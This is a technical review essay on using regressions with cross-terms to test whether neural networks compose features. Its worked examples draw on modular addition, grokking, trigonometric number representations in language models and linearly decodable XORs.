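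### Held-out combinations

If a researcher has thousands of prompts built from the eight combinations of a, b and c, a random split puts every combination in both halves. A regression can then do well by memorising eight averages. It's more demanding to leave out a combination entirely. Suppose the regressions never see the case in which a and c are true and b is false, where the correct answer is 1. They predict the following:

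| Feature family | Prediction for the unseen case |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 |
| a, b, c and all pairs | −1 |
| Saturated | 1/7 |
| z, c | 0.6 |
| z, c, zc | 1 |

The saturated family has eight weights, including the constant, but only seven inputs to fit them. With a tiny ridge penalty, it predicts the average of the seven known answers, 1/7, for the eighth input. The family with all pairs fits the seven inputs perfectly but is off by 2 on the eighth. Only the family of z, c and zc gets the eighth right, because the seven inputs include one with the same values of z and c, where b is true and a is false. On a random split, it would have tied with the saturated family.

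The ceiling still has to come from held-out examples of combinations that are in the training set, since a saturated family provides no information about combinations that aren't.

### Position in the sequence

A network that reads a sequence usually represents position, and many features change with position. If a and b are running counts, both grow along the sequence, so their product grows roughly with the square of the position. Adding a × b could then raise R² for a unit whose activation varies nonlinearly with position, even if the unit responds to neither count. Adding an indicator for each position to both feature families removes this effect.

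In the seven-domain experiments, the researcher probed networks on web-server logs for the number of large responses so far in a session. The probe scored 0.29 higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. Part of this gap could have come from position, which trained networks represent more sharply than untrained ones. Controlling for position reduced the gap to 0.22. The gap also remained when all inputs were at the same position.

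Before training, the researcher had published a prediction that this lead would be at most 0.10, reasoning that the count isn't needed to predict the next entry. A similar prediction about the starting cell of a maze also failed, with a lead of 0.15. Because the thresholds were already public, the researcher couldn't explain away either result. A cross-term test would benefit from the same practice, since it is easy to adjust the features, the layer and the size of a meaningful gain after seeing the scores.

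### Separate or joint beliefs

Some of the best-controlled comparisons come from networks that track several hidden processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent processes. Each token combines the outputs of all five into a single number from 0 to 431, so the data doesn't mark which part came from which process. An ideal observer's belief about one process takes two numbers to describe. A network could therefore represent the five beliefs separately in 10 dimensions, or as one joint belief in 242.

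The two forms differ only by the cross-terms. When the five processes are independent, the probability of a joint state is the product of their separate probabilities. Each process contributes two numbers and a constant, which gives 3⁵ = 243 products. One is a constant, and the other 242 are 10 single terms and 232 cross-terms.

The researchers' probes recovered all five beliefs accurately, but this doesn't show whether the network represents them separately or as one joint belief. Each separate belief is a sum of entries in the joint belief, so a linear probe would succeed either way. The researchers therefore counted the principal directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. They predicted 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for the joint belief. The count was about 100 before training and settled at 11. The activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full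 joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that most of the variance is additive, but weaker evidence that there are no cross-terms, because they could account for some of the remaining 5%. Comparing an encoding regression on the 10 belief numbers with one that also includes their products would directly measure how much of that 5% the products explain.

The result also depends on which training checkpoint is tested. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the separate form lose information, because uncertainty about whether a token is genuine links the five beliefs. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but at high noise levels the activations later expanded into more dimensions again. A cross-term test on an early checkpoint could therefore find almost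 no gain in a network that would show one later.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to simulated agents that react to each other's outputs. It proves that an ideal observer who sees every output can still keep separate beliefs about the agents if the beliefs start out uncorrelated. In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear probes recovered both beliefs with a held-out R² of at least 0.992.

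An R² this high is less impressive than it looks because, with the agents' roles swapped, the probes already reached at least 0.83 before training. This is probably because the sequences were only eight tokens long and even a random network retains much of its recent input. After training, the probes reached at least 0.998. The unexplained share, which is easier to compare, fell from at most 0.17 to at most 0.002. Across the two arrangements, training reduced it by a factor of 40 to 280. When the researchers paired activations with beliefs from other sequences, the probes explained almost nothing at any stage.

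They also varied the number of agents in a ring where each agent passes its output to the next. With three, four and five agents, the joint belief needs 19, 52 and 124 dimensions to reach 95% of its variance. Separate beliefs need between 2.5 and 11 times fewer dimensions, and the networks' activations stayed within one dimension of that lower count.

Ehrlich and colleagues also built a case that requires joint beliefs, which matters because a test that always finds separate beliefs would be uninformative. They hid one agent's outputs from the network, so an ideal observer can no longer track the two beliefs separately and needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Across networks trained on five random versions of the task, the average dimension count was 16 with both agents visible and 27 or 28 with one hidden. These numbers fit the theory poorly, but the count rose in all ten comparisons.

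To change one belief inside a network, the researchers fitted an encoding regression with a separate contribution from each agent and no cross-terms, then replaced one agent's belief with a belief from another sequence. In the main experiment, this moved the output about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for the altered belief. Directions from inverted decoding probes had worked badly, apparently because of the low-variance problem that Emneby and colleagues describe. The regression method worked less well with a third kind of agent, and the researchers don't know why. Three of the four replacements moved the output between 69 and 90% of the way, and the fourth left it further from the target than no change at all.

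### Scores that look comparable

Two R² values from the same study can describe different data. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports an R² of 0.85 to 0.99 for decoding displacement and elapsed time from a transformer's activations, and 0.86 to 0.99 for the encoding regressions. The encoding regressions used every individual walk and no held-out data. The decoding scores are for held-out places and times, with activations averaged over all the walks that lead there. Averaging removes variation that a regression on individual walks would have to explain, while holding out data usually lowers the score. The similar ranges therefore don't show that encoding and decoding work equally well.

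The encoding scores also lack a ceiling. Some of the shortfall is probably because the researchers represented elapsed time with a single feature, its logarithm. The network's code for time wasn't quite one-dimensional, as another direction held about 6% of its variance. Since each context had only eight steps, an indicator for each step would have captured that direction too.

The grid walks would make a good test bed for cross-terms, because changing the number of possible destinations switches the interaction on or off. Each of the four moves corresponds to a pair of signs, so the log-probabilities of the moves consist of a constant, a term for each sign and a term for their product. If the walker has one possible destination and no obstacles, the product term is exactly zero. With two possible destinations, uncertainty about which one is correct makes it nonzero. The world is otherwise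 the same, so a cross-term test on the networks' outputs should show a gain only in the two-destination task.

### Equal roles, unequal variance

Even a clean comparison on the same data can mislead about how important a feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output several features of an input separately, so that each feature had the same role. One network received 32 binary inputs. Its easy feature was the value of a single input, and its hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. With inputs coded as ±1, the hard feature is the product of those four inputs, up to sign.

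The network learned to output both the easy and the hard feature perfectly on held-out inputs. But in regressions of the last hidden layer's activations on each feature, the easy feature explained far more of the variance. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

The gap may arise because the network represents the components of the hard feature rather than the feature itself. The researchers tested this with a saturated family, which has an indicator for each of the 16 patterns of the four inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features at once, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. Both the order of learning and the variety of ways to compute a hard feature therefore seem to matter.

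Features that were true in 10% of inputs also explained less variance than those true in 50%. The researchers attribute this to training, since a network trains on fewer examples of rare features. Part of the difference must also come from how variance is calculated, because a feature that shifts the activation by the same amount whenever it is true contributes only 36% as much variance at 10% prevalence as at 50%.

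The hard feature had lower variance but affected the network's answers no less than the other feature. Lampinen and colleagues moved activations along the direction their regression gave for each feature, and could flip the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift.

An R² gain from cross-terms will often understate how much a network relies on them, because products tend to be harder to learn than single features. There's no standard correction, since the bias varies with the network. Among image classifiers trained to report colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks were biased towards colour, the easiest to learn. Residual networks, whose layers add their results to a running total, were biased towards shape, the hardest. The bias in the 32-input networks also reversed slightly when they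 were trained with a common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training).

### What a high R² can leave out

Large gaps in understanding can remain even when R² is close to 1. *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks that ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, offers as test cases for interpretability. One has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

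A reader of ARC's post fitted a formula to four of the neurons, using their values just before each new number enters. If M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and δ is how many steps ago the largest appeared, each neuron is approximately

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

where a and b take a different value for each δ. This is a cross-term regression, because it multiplies M and S by indicators for δ. The R² was 0.992, though closer to 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

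The reader said this was far from a complete explanation. The formula describes what the four neurons contain, but only part of how the weights produce it. It also doesn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the required output. Most of the other neurons remained unexamined.

ARC sets a much higher standard. It counts an explanation as adequate only if one can use it to work out the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. ARC's researchers identified what several of the neurons compute and used the idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99%. They still couldn't derive the original network's 95.3% accuracy, partly because their descriptions of the neurons were approximate and the errors grew as they moved on to more complex neurons. The largest network in the collection that they believe they more or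 less fully understand has 32 weights.

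## Modular addition: a test where the products are known

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is one of the few tasks for which theory predicts the cross-terms. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Small networks often learn this task by treating numbers as angles, and the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles contain products of the sines and cosines of each angle.

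### From a sum to products

Place the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle. The number a then sits at the angle wa, where w = 2π/p, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b means turning that point through a further angle wb. This turn moves the point (1, 0) to (cos wb, sin wb) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin wb, cos wb). The point for a is cos(wa) times the first plus sin(wa) times the second, and turning preserves such sums, so it lands at

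cos(wa) · (cos wb, sin wb) + sin(wa) · (−sin wb, cos wb)

It must also land at the angle w(a + b). Matching the coordinates gives

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Every term on the right is a feature of a times a feature of b. To get an answer, the network can then score each candidate c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

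which is highest when c equals a + b mod p. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate, this last step is only a weighted sum.

Take p = 5, so that w is 72 degrees, and add 3 and 4.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |
| 3 + 4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |

The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809, as in the last row. Candidates 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2.

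Now suppose that one unit of a network outputs cos(w(a + b)). Over all 25 pairs, with a negligible ridge penalty, encoding regressions on this unit give:

| Feature family | R² |
|---|---|
| An indicator for each value of a and of b | 0 |
| a, b and a × b as plain numbers | 0.025 |
| Cosines and sines of wa and wb | 0 |
| The same cosines and sines with their four products | 1 |

The plain product a × b is nearly useless to the probe here, even though the unit's output comes entirely from the interaction between a and b. The gain from adding cross-terms also depends on how the network stores the sum. If it stores a + b as a plain number, the sum is additive and the probe needs no cross-terms, but if it stores the sum as a point on a circle, the coordinates of that point are made up entirely of cross-terms.

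Networks usually combine several frequencies, w = 2πk/p for different whole numbers k, because a single frequency separates the candidates poorly when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. With k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

The test would be uninformative if the probe used every frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any function of a number mod p is a weighted sum of such waves. With p = 113, the waves for both inputs and all their products give 12,768 features, which are enough, with a constant term, to fit any function of the two inputs. A good fit is therefore informative only if it needs very few of these features.

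### What the fit showed in 2023

In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

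The trained network relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which includes the waves themselves and their products. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. Overfitting can't account for this, because each polynomial has only about a dozen terms and was fitted to thousands of inputs.

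The fit alone is weak evidence about the algorithm, since even ReLU units with random weights produce cross-terms. If a neuron's input is just cos(wa) + cos(wb), the single waves explain about 74% of the variance in its output, and adding the products raises this to about 96%, above the 85% threshold. The product cos(wa)cos(wb) is also an equal mixture of cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)), and only the first helps with addition.

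### What the weights and ablations added

Nanda and colleagues next examined the weights that lead from the neurons to the 113 possible answers. These weights read the neurons almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the neurons' combined activity was close to

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The identity requires two weights of equal size and opposite sign, but a regression on the products could have returned any pair of numbers. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained 93.2 to 98.2% of the variance. So the output weights keep the wave for the sum and cancel the wave for the difference. Four networks trained from other random starts used different frequencies but gave similar figures.

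The researchers also changed parts of the network and measured its test loss, which is its error on pairs it had not seen in training. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b from those polynomials | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
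| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The third row is the most instructive for cross-term regressions, because the network performs better when the single waves and the waves in a − b are removed. In the ReLU example, single waves made up about three quarters of the variance, so a large main effect can be a by-product while the network gets its answer from a smaller interaction.

Because the products were known, researchers could also follow them through training. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the relevant waves kept in the output. It began to fall well before the ordinary test loss, so the mechanism formed gradually during the long plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

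### Where the multiplication happens

None of this shows which part of the network multiplies. Nanda and colleagues suggested that attention does. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions, and in their network the weights were waves in a and b. Applying these weights to wave-shaped inputs gives products of waves, and two of the four heads appeared to work this way. But as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they did not explain how the neurons compute the terms that the algorithm needs.

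A network can manage without multiplying in attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied one whose attention weights were constant, so that it could only average the two points on the circle. ReLU neurons can then do the rest, because two of them with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. Writing x for wa and y for wb,

|cos x + cos y| − |sin x + sin y| = 2|cos((x − y)/2)| · (|cos((x + y)/2)| − |sin((x + y)/2)|)

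The last bracket has the same sign as cos(x + y), so this combination already carries information about the sum. The factor in front depends on the difference between the inputs. It is zero when they are opposite each other on the circle, and the method fails there.

Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the multiplying method the Clock. They isolated one frequency at a time and compared the network's output scores with the formula for each method. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%. Cross-terms would raise R² for either method, so telling them apart required the two specific formulas.

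Researchers now dispute whether ordinary attention produces Clocks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) model the input to each first-layer neuron as one wave in a plus one wave in b. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In the plotted examples, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in both a supposed Clock network and a Pizza. The inputs formed the shape that plain addition of two points produces. The researchers conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally.

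The studies disagree partly because they fitted their regressions at different points in the network. Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after the ReLU, where products appear even if the ReLU's input was a plain sum. The newer studies look at that input. They do not settle how much multiplying the attention heads had already done in the original network, because the newer networks used a modulus of 59 and the main theorem assumes additive neurons. Fitting the neurons' inputs in the original network with and without the four products would measure this directly.

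### One adder for numbers and variables

A network that composes should be able to use the same adder wherever the numbers come from. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition mod 59. During training, they withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form and kept some variables out of the first or second place in the sum. The network correctly answered 99.4% of problems with a withheld pair and 99.6% of those with a variable in a new place.

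Attention looks up the value of each variable and passes both values to a single layer of neurons. The vector entering that layer was nearly the same whether a problem gave the two numbers directly or through variables. To check that the layer does the adding, Exoo and colleagues removed it from the network, along with the weights just before and after it, and fed it pairs of numbers directly. It added 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

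Linear probes for the answer failed on the activations before this layer and succeeded on those after it. The layer's inputs before the ReLU were again sums of one wave per number, at least in the neuron the researchers plotted. A cross-term regression should therefore show almost no gain just before the ReLU and a clear gain just after it.

As with the shared sub-circuit in the earlier example, regressions alone cannot show that one adder serves both kinds of problem. The evidence for reuse is the matching inputs and the test of the isolated layer. The network also mastered plain addition before it learned to look up variables, which also suggests reuse. The detailed analysis covers a single training run of a very small model.

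### Waves in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, with no reason to treat 113 or 59 as special. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three of them add numbers from 0 to 99. They first compared feature families for the activation at the number a:

- a "helix", made of a itself and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100
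- a "circle", which has the same waves without a
- the powers of a, from a to a⁹
- the first nine principal components of the activations

They judged each fit by patching, an intervention that inserts an activation from one run into another. The model received a problem with the wrong first number, and the researchers inserted the fitted activation for the right one. They then measured how far the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the largest rises at any layer were:

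| Inserted activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circle | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Powers of a | 3.09 |

By construction, nine principal components explain at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional fit to the same data, so the helix cannot have had a higher R². Yet it preserved more of what the model uses to add. It also did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. However, the helix does not fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers, because the principal components did better when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide by 5 and round down.

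A side experiment shows that a high R² doesn't guarantee a fit precise enough for arithmetic. The researchers fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding by position along the line. They got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. The unexplained 0.3% of variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is more than the gap of 1 between consecutive numbers.

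These families describe one number at a time, so they contain no cross-terms. The products should appear later, when the model combines the numbers. In GPT-J, attention copies the waves for a and b to the end of the prompt, and neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into waves for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the cosine identity but could not isolate that step. The waves for a + b fit less well in Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because it uses a different type of neuron.

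### Months counted in tens

Llama's neurons are "gated", which means that each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a curve similar to a ReLU and multiplies the results. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that use this multiplication to add. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and hours. (*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* uses a harder version in which the model has to infer the interval from two other months.)

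Although the model represents the months in a circle, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February instead of adding mod 12 directly. Feucht and colleagues showed this by inserting the activation from a month question into a plain addition problem at layer 18. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the unconverted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month. Two questions with the same answer, such as March, gave 3 or 15 depending on the original sum. When the model had got the month question wrong, the inserted activation still produced the right sum 63% of the time, so many of those errors must arise in the conversion.

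The waves at layer 18 had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. The researchers fitted probes to decode these waves using only addition problems, then used the probes to steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, so the probes' directions may not be the whole mechanism.

Switching off 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in the layer, cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86%. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a factor that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the interval. One neuron, for example, multiplies a signal for hours divisible by five by a signal for intervals of one, six, eleven and so on. The activation of such a neuron is literally a cross-term. On plain addition problems,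 however, both factors depend on both numbers.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

### When theory suggests the wrong products

The months also show what can go wrong with products derived from theory. Suppose two units hold the cosine and sine of a + b with a period of 10, where a is a month from 1 to 12 and b an interval from 1 to 12. A researcher who expects addition mod 12 would fit waves with a period of 12. These are the pooled R² values for the two units:

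| Feature family | R² |
|---|---|
| An indicator for each month and each interval | 0.05 |
| Waves with a period of 12, and their products | 0.83 |
| Waves with a period of 10, and their products | 1 |

The wrong products produce a gain of nearly 0.8 because waves with periods of 10 and 12 stay nearly in phase over a single year. With intervals of up to 24 months, as in Feucht and colleagues' questions, the score for the wrong products falls to 0.54. A good test therefore uses inputs on which the rival algorithms differ.

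Modular addition has at least two specific algorithms to compare. Most tasks have none, and we know of no equivalent to the cosine identity for working out which features of a legal question or a line of code a network should multiply. A researcher who has to guess may miss an interaction completely. In the example with p = 5, the product a × b captured almost none of the interaction.

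## From a better fit to composition: the argument and its weak premises

Modular addition is a favourable case, because researchers could check the products against a known identity and against the network's weights. In most tasks a researcher starts with only the regression scores. To get from those scores to the claim that a network composes takes four premises:

1. Adding cross-terms raises R² on held-out inputs.
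2. The rise reflects a real interaction between the features.
3. The network produced this interaction by combining the features.
4. The network uses the result in the way the proposed algorithm says.

The regressions establish only the first premise, and testing the last one requires interventions. The middle two premises are easy to accept without argument because the word "interaction" suggests a purpose-built operation in the network. Both can be false even when adding cross-terms improves the fit by a large amount and shuffled product columns don't reproduce the improvement.

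### Curvature mistaken for interaction

Suppose a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and one unit of a network outputs a². A regression on a and b has an R² of 0, because a² is the same for a and −a and so has no linear correlation with a or b. Adding the product ab raises R² to 0.40, even though the unit doesn't use b.

The product helps because b is partly a copy of a. One can write b as 0.5a + 0.87u, where u is independent of a and also has a variance of 1. Then

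ab = 0.5a² + 0.87au

so the cross-term brings in the square that the regression lacked. For any correlation ρ, the covariance of a² and ab is 2ρ, and their variances are 2 and 1 + ρ². The gain is therefore

(2ρ)² / (2(1 + ρ²)) = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ²)

which is 0 for uncorrelated features, 0.08 when ρ is 0.2 and 0.90 when ρ is 0.9. Held-out data won't expose the mistake, since a and b are just as correlated there. Shuffling the product column won't either, because it also breaks the link between the product and a². But if both feature families include a² and b², the product adds nothing.

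Data Colada, a blog about research methods, uses the same example and explains it as omitted-variable bias. If a regression predicts drownings from ice-cream sales and leaves out temperature, the effect of temperature is attributed to ice cream. Likewise, if a regression leaves out a², its effect is attributed to whatever correlates with it, which here is ab. According to *Interacting With Curves*, a paper on testing interactions when effects are curved, the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

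Whether a regression finds an interaction, and with which sign, can depend on how it models each feature's own effect. Researchers used survey data on 7,748 American children to test whether the mother's and father's education, which had a correlation of 0.67, interact in their effect on how long a child expects to stay in education. A regression with the two features and their product found a positive interaction. When squares were added, the interaction became negative. When the researchers let the data determine the shape of each parent's effect, no significant interaction remained.

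Dividing the features into a few bins is only a partial cure. If one splits a and b at their medians in the example above, the interaction between the halves still explains 4% of the variance in a². Data Colada also simulated 300 scenarios with curved effects and no interaction. A popular method that fits separate regressions for low, medium and high values of one feature found false interactions more than 70% of the time in several of them. (The method's authors have since written a 26-page reply.)

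Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) give the example of a 100 km drive. Going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but going at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. The starting speed and the increase add up if one measures speed, but they interact if one measures travel time. A network's activations have no privileged scale. A unit that outputs a + b holds the same information as one that outputs e^(a + b), but only the second shows an interaction, because its output equals e^a × e^b.

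Measurement error in the features can also make the product improve the fit, even when the unit doesn't combine them. Suppose the unit still outputs a², but half the variance in the researcher's measurement of a is noise. A regression with both features and their squares reaches an R² of 0.29, and adding the product raises it to 0.33. More data would not remove this gain, because b contains information about a that the noisy measurement lacks. Researchers who use human ratings of a text's sentiment face this problem, since the ratings are at best a rough guide to whatever the network represents.

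### Flexible curves for single features

The obvious reply is to fit a flexible curve to each feature before testing any products. A generalized additive model does this by estimating a smooth function of each feature and adding these functions together. It did far better than the linear model in the 300 simulated scenarios.

Features in language models can need a lot of this flexibility. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a "manifold probe" that measures how a network represents a single concept, such as the year in which a song came out. An ordinary decoding probe would predict the year itself. The manifold probe also learns what to predict, by searching for the function f of the year that a linear probe can predict best. It minimises

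Σ(f(tᵢ) − w·hᵢ − c)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(t)² dt

where tᵢ is the year, hᵢ is the activation, w and c are the probe's weights and constant, and the last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A final regression finds the direction in which the activation moves with each function. Together, these directions and functions trace a curve through activation space.

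Modell applied the probe to Llama-2-7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and keeping half for testing. The activations linearly encoded several functions of the year, some more precisely than the year itself. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, the functions roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, the corresponding functions separated many of the states. Adding vectors along the time curve also influenced which release year the model gave, so the model seems to use at least some of this structure.

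A cross-term regression that enters the year as a single number would miss most of the curve, and the product of the year and any correlated feature could capture some of what was missed. Including the learned functions as single-feature terms would guard against this. But the manifold probe cannot itself test for interactions, because it assumes that an activation is the sum of two independently varying parts, one for the chosen concept and one for everything else.

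Flexible curves can also remove part of a real product effect. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5 and a unit outputs exactly ab, then a² and b² alone explain 64% of its variance, so the gain in explained variance from adding the product falls from 1 to 0.36. In a simulation with a similar correlation, researchers first fitted a curve to each feature and then fitted the product to what was left. They estimated a weight of about 0.45 for a product whose true weight was 1.

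When features are correlated, the data do not fully determine whether a pattern is curvature or interaction. Where the task allows it, choosing inputs so that the features vary independently solves this problem. The product of two centred features is then uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, and the false gains from curvature and from noisy measurements both disappear.

### Interactions that come for free

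Independent inputs do not show why the interaction is there. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit that receives a + b, with each feature coded as +1 or −1, a third of the variance in the output comes from the product, although the unit only adds its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Call this output r, and suppose an activation consists of the three numbers a, b and r. Then

ab = 2r − a − b − 1

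so a linear probe decodes the XOR of a and b without error.

This works for every function of the two features. A linear probe on three numbers can adjust four quantities, three weights and a constant, to match one value for each of the four combinations of two binary features. It can match any four values, provided the four activations do not lie in one plane. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested the case where they do by storing only weighted sums of a and b in 64 numbers. A linear probe for XOR then scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. But almost any nonlinearity in the network's computation will move the activations out of a single plane.

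The same counting applies to twelve binary features, which have 4,096 combinations, the same as the number of values in a Llama-2-7B activation. If the combinations landed at generic points and there were no noise, a linear probe could decode every function of the twelve features. In practice, noise sets a much lower limit, because the probe needs large weights when the points lie close to a plane, and large weights amplify noise.

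A small trained network shows how this can come about when there are many features. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 binary inputs, of which three were active at a time. There are 4,950 pairs, and the standard network had only 1,000 neurons. Each neuron learned to give every input one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 and no other input active, they respond as follows:

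| Inputs | N₁: both weights positive | N₂: only the first positive | N₃: only the second positive | N₄: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum 4(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ + N₄) is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, which is AND. The sum (20/3)(N₂ + N₃ − 2N₄) is XOR, which the network never had to compute. Other active inputs add noise, but it largely averages out over the many neurons in each group. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the readout followed a similar pattern. This fits the theory of random networks, in which cross-terms also appear without training.

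A probe that multiplies its inputs can even find an interaction between words that the network never processed together. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes probes that predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The subject's activation came from one sentence and the verb's from another, so only the probe could compare them. Thirty linear probes scored each word, and a further probe predicted agreement from the 60 scores. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, a linear combination of the scores had an AUC of 0.755. Adding one product of two weighted sums raised this to 0.955.

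### XORs with no obvious use

Newgas also proposes an answer to a puzzle that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, described in 2024. A colleague had suggested that when a language model represents two features linearly, it tends to represent their XOR linearly too. Marks doubted this, but the experiments that followed supported it.

Marks used statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", with and without the word "not". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B in layer 14 at the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. The probes could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (the XOR of the two features), although this information has no obvious use. Marks then subtracted each group's average activation from the statements with "not"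 and those without it. The probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with the other features. In every case Marks tried, the probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

Some of these XORs are useful. For example, the truth of a statement that may be negated is the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether the claim would be true without it, so computing this XOR would help a model judge such statements. But Marks also found XORs of arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana". The fit in a cross-term test is not enough to distinguish useful XORs from arbitrary ones.

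The result seemed to prove too much. XORs of XORs would follow, and 20 features would produce about a million combinations. Probes should also fail whenever an unrelated feature changed. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on inputs where b is always −1. On those inputs the XOR, −ab, is identical to a, so a probe would rely on both equally and predict (a − ab)/2. When b changes to +1, this is always zero, and the probe is left guessing. Yet a probe that Marks trained to recognise true statements on the "Alice" half worked well on the "Bob" half. (It did less well when trained without negations and tested with them.)

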